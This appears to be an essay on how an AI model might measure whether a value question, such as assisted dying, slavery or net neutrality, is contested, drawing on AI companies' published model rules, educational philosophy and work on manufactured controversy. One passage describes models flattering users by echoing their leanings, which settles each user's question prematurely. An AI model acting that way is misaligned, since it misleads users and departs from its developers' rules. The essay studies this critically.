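# Measuring how contested a value question is before an AI settles it

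## Why an AI needs to know whether a value question is contested

A value question is a question about what is right, good or fair, which facts alone do not answer. For example, how many terminally ill patients ask their doctors for help to die is a factual question, but whether the law should let the doctors agree is a value question. Most public arguments involve both kinds. Opponents of assisted dying often fear that relatives will put pressure on the sick, and researchers can look for signs of such pressure where the practice is legal. But even if legislators knew how often it happened, they would still have to judge how much pressure on some patients is acceptable in order to give others relief.

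Many people now take value questions to language models as well as to friends, clergy, newspapers and family doctors. Language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues, and they write by making one such prediction after another. The companies behind the best-known models want them to respond differently depending on whether a question is contested. A question may count as contested because many people stand on each side, because informed people see serious arguments on each side, or because courts, parliaments and professions still treat it as open. A question can be contested by one of these standards and settled by another, which is much of the reason it is hard to measure how contested a question is.

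### How one default answer settles a question

A base model, which is a language model after only its first round of training, has no single answer to a value question. Given the words "Doctors who help terminally ill patients die are", it may continue with praise on one run and condemnation on the next, because its training text contains both. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude run on models that have also gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and give preferred answers. Some of the material for this training usually comes from annotators, people whom a company pays or recruits to label texts or rate a model's answers. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, explains that a language model can continue any text, while the tuned model plays one participant in a conversation, the assistant. The assistant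 has a recognisable manner and, on many questions, a usual answer.

A model that usually gives the same answer to a contested question can keep many people from hearing the other view. Suppose that 60 per cent of a country's adults would let doctors help terminally ill patients die and 40 per cent would not. If a million people each ask a randomly chosen neighbour, about 400,000 will hear from someone who opposes this. If they ask a model tuned to favour the more popular answer, possibly none of them will hear the opposing view. Real models' answers vary with how users frame the question, so the minority view seldom disappears completely. Tuning can also favour the minority. If the annotators or the company's staff lean that way, everybody may hear the view of the 40 per cent instead.

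Newspapers have large readerships too, but readers know that an editorial is one paper's opinion and can buy another paper. A chatbot answers in private, in the same tone it uses to correct a spreadsheet. According to OpenAI, its models already had hundreds of millions of users in 2025. The company can also change the usual answer centrally. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four revisions of the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026, and a fifth followed in October 2026. When a revision changes a default and the models are trained to follow it, the answer changes for everyone who has not asked for something else, whether or not their own views have changed.

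A model's default behavior sometimes settles a value question that the user never raised. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The rules require the model to supply the plan without first asking the user to consider whether the venture is ethical. A decent reason for this is that the user asked for a plan, not moral advice. Still, the default reflects a view about whether an adviser should object to selling cigarettes, and the model applies that view to everyone who asks for such a plan.

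The effect is harder to notice when there is no conversation. A foundation might have a model score ten thousand grant applications for "social benefit", including one from a group that campaigns for assisted dying and one from a hospice that campaigns against it. If the scores lead it to fund only one of them, the foundation has in effect taken a side, perhaps without any of its staff knowing there was a side to take. The losing applicant also has no argument to reply to.

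### Published rules already turn on contestedness

The companies' rules for their models depend on a judgement about which questions are contested. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should take no stance on euthanasia but should say that slavery is wrong. Where several views exist, it should give each one attention in proportion to how widely it is accepted and how well the evidence supports it.

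*Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is a comparable document from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for the model, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. The constitution runs to 84 pages, according to Sibarium (2026) in *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’*, and is meant to instil good judgement rather than give the model a list of rules. If anything, this makes it more important for the model to recognise when consensus is missing, because it can't rely on looking the topic up in a list of forbidden ones.

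OpenAI has since reorganised its rules around five values, including honesty and human agency (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, 29 October 2026). Approaching questions objectively remains one of the stronger defaults, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from a guess about what they would like to hear. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found them philosophically and practically similar. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose", because such a model substitutes its own judgement for people's. This concern is very close to the worry about an AI settling open questions.

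To apply any of these rules, a model needs something like a measurement. The word "acceptance" leaves open whose acceptance counts. A view on assisted dying may have majority support in one country and little in another, and doctors may differ from patients within the same country. "Evidential support" is clear enough for the claim that legalisation leads to pressure on patients, but it is much less clear what would count as evidence that a dying person has a right to a doctor's help. Acceptance and evidential support can also conflict, as when a popular view rests on a factual mistake, and "in proportion to" leaves open how to weigh one against the other. "Consensus" needs a threshold, which could be 95 per cent agreement, 80 per cent, or the agreement of everyone who has studied the matter.

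OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in August 2025, when it compared its written rules, the Model Spec, with public preferences. Participants each ranked four possible answers to a prompt. OpenAI then had a reasoning model, called the Model Spec Ranker, rank the same answers by applying the Spec. The company acknowledged that the Spec is "inherently underspecified" and that the ranking would depend partly on which model interpreted it. It gave the example of a sentence about fulfilling requests from any point on the opinion spectrum. If that sentence can be read in different ways, two models that both follow it faithfully could well differ in which questions they treat as open.

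Mowshowitz's main new complaint about the October 2026 text is that many of its added examples have overdetermined answers and so help little with difficult cases. The older pairing of euthanasia and slavery has the same weakness, because almost everyone can already see which of the two is open. A model that has learned only from that pair has little to go on with questions such as whether parents may smack their children or whether the law should let people sell a kidney.

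OpenAI's position is also somewhat awkward. In March 2026 it argued that even very capable models still need explicit public rules, because they often work where there is "no one morally correct answer upon which everyone can agree". In the same post, it said its models should follow a fixed order of authority among instructions, because training them to choose which instructions to obey by the company's own idea of the social good would leave OpenAI adjudicating morality at a very broad level. But treating slavery as a settled question and euthanasia as a contested one is also adjudication, on a smaller scale. It is hard to see how OpenAI could avoid this, since a model that gave the case for slavery equal time would be treating that question as open, which is also a position. OpenAI collects public feedback on the Spec, and anyone at the company can propose changes, but a group of its own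 staff approves the final text. Without an outside measure of contestedness, that group's judgment determines which questions count as settled.

### False balance and premature settlement

A model can misjudge how contested a value question is in two ways. One is false balance, or treating a settled question as open. For example, a student asks whether slavery should be legal, and the model lays out considerations for and against and leaves the student to decide. The other is premature settlement, or treating an open question as settled, as when a student asks whether doctors may help terminally ill patients die and the model replies that they obviously may, or obviously may not.

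A model that always presents both sides will never settle a contested question prematurely, but it will also give false balance to settled ones, such as whether slavery was wrong. Always giving a verdict avoids false balance but means taking a side on contested questions such as euthanasia. A model can reduce both errors only if it can tell the two kinds of question apart, at least roughly.

The discussion of OpenAI's first Spec, from 2024, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* includes the charge of "bothsidesism" and the suspicion that popular opinion would end up determining what gets attention and even what counts as true. One contributor granted that vague even-handedness is common among institutions that do not want to look biased, but thought it too crude where the stakes are high. They wanted developers to aim at good moral and political epistemology, meaning sound habits for working out what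 to believe on such matters, and to make the AI acutely aware of the difference between facts and values. The complaints about bothsidesism and popular opinion are slightly in tension, because reducing both-sides answers means deciding that some views deserve less room, and the easiest way to decide that is to count how many people hold each view.

Flattery can lead a model to settle the same question prematurely in opposite ways. A model that picks up users' leanings and agrees with them will tell one person that assisted dying is plainly right and the next that it is plainly wrong. Its answers look balanced on average, but each user has been told that the question is closed. The rule against guessing at a preferred perspective would prevent this if models obeyed it. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not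 yet fully reflect the Spec. A model can therefore still give the wrong answer even when the written judgement about how contested a question is was sound.

Premature settlement may also be harder to detect afterwards than false balance. If enough people adopt the answer they keep hearing, later polls will show more agreement than earlier ones, and that agreement will look like evidence that the model was right to treat the question as settled. This can happen without anyone intending it. False balance could do similar damage by making an abandoned position seem respectable enough to win new supporters.

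### Signals, kinds of dissent and three test questions

A signal is any measurable trace that serves as evidence that a question is contested. Four are in use or under study:

- Disagreement among annotators shows up when several people label the same text, or rate the same answer, and their judgements differ.
- Opinion polls ask people directly. The better ones use a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection, while an opt-in sample consists of volunteers.
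- Controversy detection is software that classifies topics or texts as controversial from their wording or from behaviour around them, such as edit wars on Wikipedia.
- Language models can also simulate public opinion, by generating survey answers in place of human respondents. Researchers call the result a silicon sample.

All four detect some kind of dissent, but different kinds call for different treatment. Reasonable disagreement persists among informed, sincere people who reason competently, and philosophers dispute why. Fringe dissent is a view that very few people hold, without reasons that informed people on other sides take seriously. In a manufactured controversy, people who stand to gain create or exaggerate the appearance of disagreement. A model that treats fringe dissent or a manufactured controversy as reasonable disagreement creates false balance, while dismissing reasonable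 disagreement as fringe leads to premature settlement.

Three questions make a useful test of whether a signal can separate these kinds.

A signal of how contested a value question is should find reasonable disagreement over whether doctors may help terminally ill patients die. Informed people still disagree about this after long reflection, and they can usually state the other side's case. A signal that misses this disagreement, perhaps because it draws on too narrow a group of people, is of little use for subtler questions.

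A measure of how contested a question is should detect almost no disagreement about *Should slavery be legal?*, and should classify any it does detect as fringe. This is harder than it sounds. People argue fiercely about the history of slavery, monuments and reparations, so a measure that responds to heated language around a topic could easily mark the question of legality as contested too. Polls also always turn up a few respondents who choose an outrageous answer, some of them by mistake or as a joke.

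*Should governments repeal net neutrality rules?* These rules forbid internet providers from blocking or slowing particular traffic, or charging extra to prioritize it. There is a real dispute about both facts (do the rules discourage investment in networks?) and values (how far should a provider's freedom to run its own network give way to equal treatment of its users?). But the American regulator also received millions of fake comments before it repealed its rules in 2017, so some of the apparent dispute was manufactured. A good signal has to register the real dispute without counting fake comments as people's views.

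## What makes a question contested: numbers, reasons or public standing

Philosophers of education have argued since at least the 1970s about which questions a teacher should present as open. Their problem resembles the AI developer's, because a teacher speaks with authority to people who may never have heard the other side. Directive teaching aims to persuade pupils of an answer, while non-directive teaching aims only to teach them the arguments. Most participants in the debate think contested questions call for non-directive teaching, but they disagree about what makes a question contested.

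Under the behavioural standard, a question is contested if people in fact disagree about it. Under the epistemic standard, it is contested if people can hold opposing views on it without being unreasonable. Under the political standard, it is contested if it is an active issue in public life, for example in elections, courts or parliaments.

### Numbers: do people in fact disagree?

Bertucio (2016), in *Alasdair MacIntyre and Contemporary Capacity for the Epistemic Criterion*, traces the behavioural standard to Charles Bailey, who in 1971 treated controversy as a social fact that can occur in any area of knowledge. The argument for it goes roughly like this:

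1. People with unusual influence over what others believe should not use it to close a question that their society still disputes.
2. Anyone can find out whether a society disputes a question without first deciding who is right.
3. So people with such influence should treat a question as open whenever there is a dispute about it.

Deferring to every dispute would let any group reopen any question by disagreeing. Michael Hand, the best-known critic of the standard, points to people who deny that the earth is round, as David Aldridge relates in *Reading Task*, a study guide to Hand's work. In 2014 a school assignment in California asked eighth graders to examine whether the Holocaust had happened, and Bertucio notes that Bailey's standard would allow the assignment, since Holocaust deniers exist. A defender of the standard could set a threshold, so that a question counts as contested only if,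 say, a tenth of the population dissents. That would exclude flat-earthers, but also any small group that has noticed something everyone else has missed.

The claim that anyone can check for a dispute also needs qualifying, because somebody has to decide whom to ask, just as anyone applying OpenAI's rules has to decide whose acceptance counts. But the choice is visible, and a critic can repeat the count with another group, which is an advantage over standards that depend on someone's assessment of the arguments.

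Robert Dearden, who proposed the epistemic standard in 1981, had two further complaints about the behavioural standard. One was that children argue about capital cities, which nobody would call controversial. The other was that deferring to every dispute encourages relativism, the idea that whatever a group believes is true for that group. According to *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016), Hand thought neither complaint worked as it stood. He argued that the capital city is controversial for those children, and that Dearden had neither shown that the behavioural standard would make anyone a relativist nor given a principle explaining why that would be bad.

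Hand's own objection seems better. People dispute many questions that have satisfactory answers, and they ignore others that have no settled answer, because the matter is too remote from their concerns. Ignored questions are a serious problem for an AI, whose users may ask whether it is wrong to read a dead parent's diary, or how much a rich sister owes a poor brother. Pollsters may never have asked about these questions, and there may be no public dispute to detect. There could then be few dissenters only because few people have thought about the question.

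### Reasons: can reasonable people disagree?

Dearden's alternative was to treat an issue as open when "contrary views can be held on it without those views being contrary to reason". Hand developed the argument for this in the 2008 article "What should we teach as controversial?", and Hand (2026), in *Revisited*, defended it again after surveying the objections it had attracted. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, finds two separate arguments in Hand's work, one against staying neutral on settled questions and one against taking sides on open ones. Put together, they run:

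1. The central aim of education is to make students able and inclined to think and act rationally.
2. A teacher who stays neutral when the evidence is decisive gives students the impression that agreement, rather than evidence, is what justifies belief.
3. A teacher who persuades students of a view when the evidence is not decisive must have used something other than evidence, and that is indoctrination.
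4. So teachers should promote an answer when, and only when, the contrary answers are contrary to reason.

Critics of the premise about the aim of education can reply that schools have other aims too. Some writers want schools to prepare students for the political arguments they will meet, including bad ones. Hand's defenders can answer that students who can't tell good arguments from bad ones are poorly prepared for both.

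Warnick and Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, attack the premise about neutrality. When a teacher sets a maths problem without giving the answer, students don't conclude that there is no answer or that reasons are unimportant, because they understand that they are supposed to work it out. Tillson accepts this but defends the epistemic standard on other grounds for what he calls momentous propositions, where being wrong or uninformed does serious harm. Doctors who knew that smoking causes cancer but mentioned it only when asked would be doing wrong, whether or not their silence affected anyone's rationality.

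I suspect that Warnick and Smith's example would carry less weight for chatbots anyway.

Unlike a class that meets again next week, a user may leave with the first answer and never return to the problem. Treating a settled question as open can also be dishonest. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), Hand says that presenting a well-justified moral standard, such as keeping promises, as a matter of reasonable disagreement is tantamount to deception.

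Hand's weakest premise is the one about indoctrination. As Tillson points out, evidence can make a belief reasonable without making disbelief unreasonable, and a teacher who persuades students with such evidence has not bypassed their reason. Tillson nevertheless thinks it wrong to push such views, because students end up more confident than the evidence allows. They should not, for example, be as sure that an asteroid killed the dinosaurs as they are that dinosaurs existed.

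### Who judges what is reasonable?

A more general objection to the epistemic standard is that it makes someone the judge of reason. Dearden used "reason" to mean the public knowledge, critical standards and methods of checking that people have developed by a given time. This works well for Dearden's example, the far side of the moon. Bertucio argues that moral debate has no such shared body of knowledge, so whoever declares a moral question closed is only stating a preference. In practice the majority of educators, or the loudest of them, will decide, and the epistemic standard turns back into the behavioural one.

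David Archard argued in 1998 that sincere and careful people can disagree endlessly about whether a reason is a good one. Hand replied that conscientious reasoners are not normally confused and have reached rational agreement on important questions in most areas of life. Bertucio doubts that this describes arguments about abortion, euthanasia or torture. Dearden had also seen the difficulty and asked whether voting or experts could resolve it, but took some comfort in the thought that people often agree on which questions are controversial.

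Judging a question by numbers, reasons or public standing sometimes gives different answers. Hess, in *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education* (2004), describes a teacher, a member of Amnesty International, who held that the death penalty was not a controversial issue because it had a clear right answer. Hand (2007), in *Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?*, concluded that the moral status of homosexual acts is a closed question because the objections to them are rationally indefensible. Hand examined the opposing arguments at length, and the teacher may have done so too, but an outsider who sees only the two verdicts cannot tell which rests on a sound assessment. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* (2020), a reply to Hand, warns that teachers will often misjudge controversial standards as uncontroversial because of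 bias and a lack of theoretical knowledge.

All this is a strong reason not to trust a single judge, but a weaker reason to reject the standard. People can be wrong about which views are reasonable even if some views are unreasonable. One remedy is to ask specialists. Anders and Shudak would call an issue controversial when the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree. But for value questions, it is hard to say who these experts are. Doctors who care for the dying know a great deal about pain, and moral philosophers know the arguments, but neither group has obvious authority over what a dying person is owed. A panel drawn from several sides seems safer, provided it discloses its own disagreements.

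### Rawls and the burdens of judgement

John Rawls, the American political philosopher, offered an explanation of lasting disagreement that does not assume that anyone is foolish or selfish. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) Rawls listed six "burdens of judgement", difficulties that lead reasonable people to different conclusions even when they reason well. Assisted dying involves all of them:

- Evidence is often conflicting and hard to assess. Researchers can look at the same figures from a place where assisted dying is legal and disagree about whether patients there are under pressure.
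- People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Two doctors can both want to relieve suffering and protect vulnerable patients, and still rank these aims in opposite orders.
- Concepts are vague at the edges. "Terminally ill" plainly covers someone with a week to live, but perhaps not someone with a slow disease that will kill in ten years.
- A person's whole experience of life affects how they read evidence and weigh values. A nurse who has watched many painful deaths may see the question differently from a disabled person who has heard strangers call such a life not worth living.
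- Different kinds of moral consideration can stand on each side, with no obvious way to compare them. A patient's claim to decide is a different kind of thing from a doctor's duty not to kill.
- No set of institutions has room for every value. A hospice cannot offer an assisted death to all who ask and also promise that no patient there will ever have to face that choice.

Rawls contrasted these burdens with prejudice, self-interest and wilfulness, which also produce disagreement. Pluralism as such means only that people hold different views, whatever the cause. Reasonable pluralism is the diversity of views that remains among reasonable people, and Rawls expected it to be a permanent result of free institutions. A headcount measures pluralism as such, whereas the epistemic standard is meant to identify reasonable pluralism.

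For Rawls, being reasonable also includes a willingness to offer others fair terms and keep to them. A defender of slavery fails this requirement, however clever the argument, because slavery offers the slave no terms. Critics object that this builds a moral verdict into the definition of reasonableness. It does, but the requirement is fairly minimal, and both sides of the assisted dying debate can meet it. Another objection is that Rawls used the burdens of judgment mainly to explain disagreement about religion and the good life, when they seem to apply just as well to justice. Rawls partly conceded this, allowing that reasonable citizens will support different liberal conceptions of justice.

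People can take a side in a disagreement they regard as reasonable. In 1997 Rawls and five other philosophers urged the US Supreme Court to recognise a right to a doctor's help in dying. Finding that a question is contested therefore doesn't imply that all the answers are equally good.

### Disagreement between equals

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have asked how people should respond when they learn that an epistemic peer disagrees with them. A peer is someone equally well informed and equally good at reasoning about the matter. In a 2007 article, David Christensen imagined two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and have been equally reliable in the past. One is confident that each share is $43, and the other that it is $45. Christensen argued that both should become much less confident. Adam Elga defended a similar view the same year, that a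 peer's opinion deserves as much weight as one's own.

Thomas Kelly resisted this, arguing in 2005 that if one friend has added correctly and the other has not, the evidence still favours the correct sum, and the disagreement alone need not change that. Kelly later gave the peer's opinion some weight, alongside the original evidence. Kelly also pointed out that whether people actually disagree can be an accident of history, since a tyrant who killed every dissenter would produce unanimity without improving any argument. This objection to the behavioural standard also applies to milder ways of silencing people.

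If Christensen and Elga are even partly right, the number of people who hold a view can be evidence about the reasons for it. If a thousand informed people independently reached the opposite view, that should shake anyone's confidence. Their disagreement should matter much less if they all copied the view from the same pamphlet, because they then add little evidence beyond the author's own opinion.

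It is hard to say who counts as a peer on a moral question. Elga considered two friends who disagree about abortion and about related matters, such as whether human beings have souls. Each thinks the other is wrong about many questions that bear on abortion, so neither has to regard the other as a peer. This may be a fair account of what each friend can believe, but it wouldn't work as a way to measure how contested a question is, because each camp could disqualify the other. A measurement would need criteria for competence that both camps accept, such as knowledge of the relevant facts.

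Sometimes the conclusion itself is a sign of error. In another version of Christensen's example, the friend announces a share of $450, which is more than the whole bill, so it is sensible to assume that the friend has made a mistake. Most people now regard a defence of slavery in much the same way. But many slaveholders were just as sure that the abolitionists were mistaken.

### Public standing: is the question live?

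The term "political criterion" has two different meanings. Hand used it for the view that a moral question is open when the public values of a liberal democratic state do not imply an answer. Hand rejected this view because it confuses what a state may enforce with what a teacher may recommend. In Aldridge's account of the argument, schools can encourage healthy eating even though the state should not force anyone to eat well. Anders and Shudak add that public values change. Divorce, for example, was once regarded as plainly wrong, then went through a period of real controversy, and came to be regarded as plainly acceptable.

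The political standard here is the other idea, which Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy, in *The Political Classroom* (2015), call political authenticity. An issue is controversial if it has traction on ballots, in courts and legislatures, in party platforms or in political movements. The argument has two main premises:

1. Students need practice with the political debates of their own time in order to take part in them.
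2. Public institutions and movements show which debates those are, as opposed to matters that people merely toss around.
3. So teachers should present the issues found there as open.

A live debate may rest on a factual mistake, in which case practicing it could teach students to take false claims seriously. Jordan (2021), in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, a history teacher's discussion of the book, gives the example of climate change, which is politically open, however good the evidence, as long as enough people to win an election reject the science. In a 2017 interview with the magazine Kappan, Hess addresses this problem by dividing the question. Whether human activity is changing the climate is settled, but what governments should do about it is open. The U.S. Intellectual History Blog describes a similar division by the philosopher Emily Robertson, who separates disputes between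 experts and the public from disputes among experts.

Dividing the question helps less when the difficulty is moral. The teacher Joel Kushner asked students whether US military intelligence should use torture, a live issue because the Bush administration defended harsh interrogation. He later realised that the reading materials had steered the class towards "no". Jordan reports that Hess and McAvoy thought the steering was wrong, since Kushner had framed the question as open, but recognised that wanting an authentic debate conflicted with respecting human dignity. An AI that judged whether a question was contested by public standing alone would have had to include the case for torture because a government was making it.

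The premise that institutions show which debates are live has a different weakness, which is that powerful people can put questions on the agenda and keep others off it. Hess and McAvoy accept that their standard has limits and ask teachers to use judgement. Jordan observes that this brings the test of reason back in. Bezalel argues in *Of Conspiracy and Controversy* that the behavioural and political standards both fail in principle for conspiracy theories, where the epistemic standard is necessary. Public standing is good evidence that a decision is pending, but much weaker evidence that the arguments on each side deserve a hearing.

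### The test questions, and abolitionism

Assisted dying is contested by all three standards in many countries. People disagree about it, the burdens of judgement explain why, and voters and courts have repeatedly taken it up. Oregon's voters narrowly approved it in 1994, and Canada's Supreme Court struck down a ban in 2015. The standards could diverge in a country where nearly everyone shares one view and no party raises the matter. The reasons for the opposing view would be as good there as anywhere else, but the question would look settled in both polls and parliamentary records.

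A headcount on whether slavery should be legal would include a few dissenters, so it would need a threshold to exclude them. The question is closed if judged by reasons, although people disagree about why slavery is wrong. *On Justification in Moral Education* (Prendergast, 2025) describes widespread reasonable disagreement about what justifies morality. A measurement therefore has to separate disagreement about an answer from disagreement about the reasons for it. Measuring public standing requires similar care. In November 2024 Californians voted down a proposal to end forced labour in prisons, a practice the proposal's supporters presented as a remnant of slavery. Software that searched ballots for the word "slavery" would have found a live dispute about prison labour, which is a different question from whether slavery should be legal.

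If reasons are what make a question contested, the fake comments on net neutrality matter little, because a million copies of a comment add no argument that the first copy lacked. They can badly distort a count, however, and they were in a regulator's official file, where someone would look for signs of public standing. The issue has public standing even without them, since the regulator restored the rules in 2024 after their repeal, and a federal appeals court struck them down in January 2025.

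Abolitionism in the United States of the 1830s is a harder test because a small minority was right. Few white Americans then supported immediate abolition, and a poll of voters with a ten per cent threshold might well have classed it as fringe. A poll that included the roughly two million people in slavery would have had a very different result, so the seemingly technical choice of whom to count would have decided whether abolition was classed as fringe.

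Under Dearden's definition of reason, what counted as reasonable would also have depended on the standards of the day. Bertucio objects that this definition does not allow for a period whose prevailing moral reasoning is poor. Tillson notes that a minority can know something before the experts accept it, as Darwin did about natural selection. Abolitionists argued from premises that many of their opponents professed, including the equality of men in the Declaration of Independence. A fair assessment of those arguments would at least have marked the question of slavery as open. But the assessors would have come from the society in which Thomas Dew, a college professor, published a long defence of slavery in 1832.

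Public standing gave mixed signs about whether slavery was contested. Virginia's legislature debated emancipation in the winter of 1831 to 1832, but from 1836 to 1844 the US House of Representatives refused to consider petitions against slavery. A measure based on House debates would have missed the dispute. Hess and McAvoy's standard does better because it includes political movements, and abolitionists were organising and sending petitions throughout. A measurement in 1835 should not have reported the question as settled against the abolitionists, though it would be too much to expect it to report that they were right.

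### Questions that tip

Questions can move between open and settled, which Hess calls tipping. In the Kappan interview, Hess defines an issue as settled when there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well warranted, and as open when it is a matter of live controversy. Whether women should vote went from open to settled in the United States. Same-sex marriage was moving the same way when *The Political Classroom* appeared, with support growing in polls. Questions can also go from settled to open. The United States ratified a treaty against torture in 1994, yet within a decade officials were defending methods that critics called torture. Hess remarked in 2017 that Americans were debating many questions that "we thought were settled". Saint Louis University's *Approaches to political discussion in the classroom* gives the legalisation of sports gambling as an example of a question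 in transition.

When a question is tipping between open and closed, people argue about whether it is still open as well as about its answer. Some teachers in Hess and McAvoy's study wanted to teach same-sex marriage as a closed question and compared opposition to it with racism. Bertucio observes that opponents saw declaring the question closed as another move in the conflict. An AI that declares such a question closed makes the same move, with a far larger audience than any teacher has.

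Numbers, reasons and public standing need not shift at the same time. A court can end the legal dispute over a question in a day, while public opinion can take decades to follow and the arguments may not change. A measurement of how contested a question is should therefore state the date and place it applies to. An average of ten years of polls could completely hide a shift in opinion, and a language model's training text may describe the question as it stood before the shift.

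### What a measurement must detect

Under the behavioural standard, a measurement has to show how many real people in a named population hold each answer at a given time. It has to separate conflicting answers from missing ones, since people with no opinion are not dissenters, and it needs a defensible threshold.

The epistemic standard requires evidence about the people who disagree and about their arguments. This includes whether the people are informed and sincere and reached their views independently, whether competent opponents take their reasons seriously, and whether the disagreement survives when both sides have the same facts. If it survives because people differ in experience, interpretation or the weight they give to considerations, that is good evidence of reasonable disagreement. If correcting a factual error ends the disagreement, the value question probably didn't cause it.

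Under the political standard, a question is contested when people are disputing a decision about it through a vote, a lawsuit, a bill or an organised movement. Anyone measuring this has to identify the exact question and jurisdiction, and also look outside official institutions in case those in charge have refused to hear the matter.

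## Fringe dissent and manufactured controversy

A view is fringe if it has little support, whereas calling a controversy manufactured is a claim about where the appearance of disagreement came from, so either term can apply without the other.

Most people who think the earth is flat are sincere, so their dissent is fringe but not manufactured. In the American dispute over net neutrality, a campaign generated millions of fake comments for a position that some economists and legislators really held, so the controversy was partly manufactured but the view was not fringe. The tobacco industry's denial that smoking causes lung cancer was eventually both fringe and manufactured. Discover's *The Lonely Grave of Galileo Galilei* similarly distinguishes denialism from manufactured controversy, pointing out that someone can reject a scientific consensus without an ulterior motive.

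Fringe dissent and manufactured controversy also distort a headcount in different ways. A threshold, such as ignoring any view with less than five per cent support, removes most fringe dissent. It does not filter out a campaign that can add millions of names, so somebody also has to check whether those names belong to people who hold the view.

### How campaigners make a settled question look open

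A 1969 internal memo at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson described the firm's strategy as "Doubt is our product" and called doubt "the means of establishing a controversy". The industry did not need to win the argument about lung cancer, because governments could delay regulation and smokers could put off quitting as long as the question seemed unsettled.

Ceccarelli (2010), in *Controversy Over Uncertainty*, compared three cases: scepticism about global warming, the South African government's doubts about AIDS science, and the American campaign for intelligent design, the idea that living things show evidence of a designer. In each, campaigners told the public that scientists were divided when there was little or no disagreement. Ceccarelli, who studies rhetoric, found two strategies. Campaigners use an "epistemological filibuster" to delay a policy by insisting on more research first,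 as opponents of limits on carbon emissions did. They use a "fairplay wedge" to get a new policy adopted in the name of fairness, as supporters of intelligent design did when they asked schools to teach both sides of a supposed scientific debate over evolution.

Both strategies exploit the expectation, common among journalists, judges and teachers, that a question has two sides and each deserves a hearing. Scientists who refuse to debate look dogmatic, but agreeing to debate suggests to the audience that the sides are equally strong. A language model told to present several perspectives when there is no consensus has the same weakness, because a campaign only has to create the appearance of disagreement.

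Scholars usually prove that a controversy was manufactured by finding a document in which the campaigners admit it. Besides the tobacco memo, Ceccarelli cites a strategy paper on the environment by the Republican pollster Frank Luntz and a planning paper from the Discovery Institute, which promotes intelligent design. Inconsistent arguments can also reveal a campaign. Before becoming South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki argued that AIDS patients should have even unproven drugs because waiting for certainty was unethical. As president, he cited uncertainty as a reason to withhold drugs that trials had shown to work. Such evidence is convincing, but it often emerges years after people need to answer the question.

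Ceccarelli's 2008 definition of a manufactured controversy, as *Skeptical* writers and others have repeated it, includes a motive. *Understanding Manufactroversies* quotes a version in which profit or extreme ideology drives the campaign, and its organisers intend to confuse the public about something "not in dispute". Harker's *Created controversies and how to detect them* (2015) puts more weight on the result, which is that the public believes those best qualified to judge are deeply divided when they broadly agree.

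Both accounts compare the public impression with actual expert opinion, but a value question has no body of experts whose agreement would settle it. The comparison can still work if the general population takes the experts' place. An observer could compare how divided people seem to be, judging by petitions and letters, with how divided a properly drawn sample is. A large gap would be good evidence that the controversy was manufactured, but it would not show whether either side had good reasons.

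### Weinel's four criteria

In *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, the sociologist of science Weinel (2008) wanted a test that policymakers could use during a dispute without judging the science themselves or guessing at anyone's motives. Weinel imagined becoming convinced that kiwi fruit cause lung cancer and sending out a press release. Newspapers report the claim, kiwi eaters with cancer come forward, and pressure groups demand a ban. Scientists object, so there is a disagreement, but it hardly gives a government reason to consider banning kiwi imports. Weinel drew four criteria from the example and classed a dispute as counterfeit if it fails any one of them.

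**Conceptual continuity** requires a claim's supporters to try to keep as much of existing science as they can, even if the claim is revolutionary. In 2000 South Africa's health minister sent provincial health departments a book chapter by William Cooper, which attributed HIV to a plot by the Illuminati, aliens and the CIA. Cooper made no attempt to fit this claim with anything known about viruses.

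The nearest equivalent for a value question is to require a view to appeal to something other people already think matters, such as suffering, freedom or fairness. This requirement excludes very little, since even defenders of slavery in the 1830s quoted the Bible and had a long tradition behind them. A secular assessor might also wrongly exclude the belief that only God may end a life, which has shaped thinking about assisted dying for centuries.

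**Expertise of the originator.** For a dispute to count as genuine, whoever starts it must know the subject through training, long practice or sustained contact with specialists. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told one of the houses of South Africa's parliament that AZT, a drug that roughly halved the transmission of HIV from mother to child, might be dangerously toxic, and he urged members to read about it on the internet. Weinel found that Mbeki had relied almost entirely on reading, including material from a small group who denied that HIV causes AIDS, and had only brief contact with scientists.

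The expertise criterion mostly fails for value questions. Nobody needs a qualification to object to being enslaved, and the people with the most at stake may have no professional standing. Weinel allows for expertise gained outside formal science, citing a well-known case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, and on value questions such people are often the most important witnesses. The criterion still supports a narrower requirement that people who rest a moral view on a factual claim should know whether the claim is true.

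The **constitutive work** test requires that somebody has done the research the claim depends on. In 1998 Andrew Wakefield, a London gastroenterologist, suggested at a press conference that the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine might cause autism. Wakefield probably had enough expertise to pass the previous test. But the accompanying paper in *The Lancet* described only 12 children and stated that it had not proved an association. *The Lancet* retracted the paper in 2010. Weinel had classed the controversy as counterfeit in 2008, without relying on any finding of misconduct.

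In moral argument, the equivalent work is stating a position carefully, drawing out its consequences and replying to objections. Both sides of the assisted dying debate have done a great deal of it. The criterion can help identify slogans that have no developed argument behind them, but it puts new questions at a disadvantage, along with questions that hardly anyone has written about at length, such as whether to read a dead parent's diary. It also favors positions whose supporters can pay for books and research institutes.

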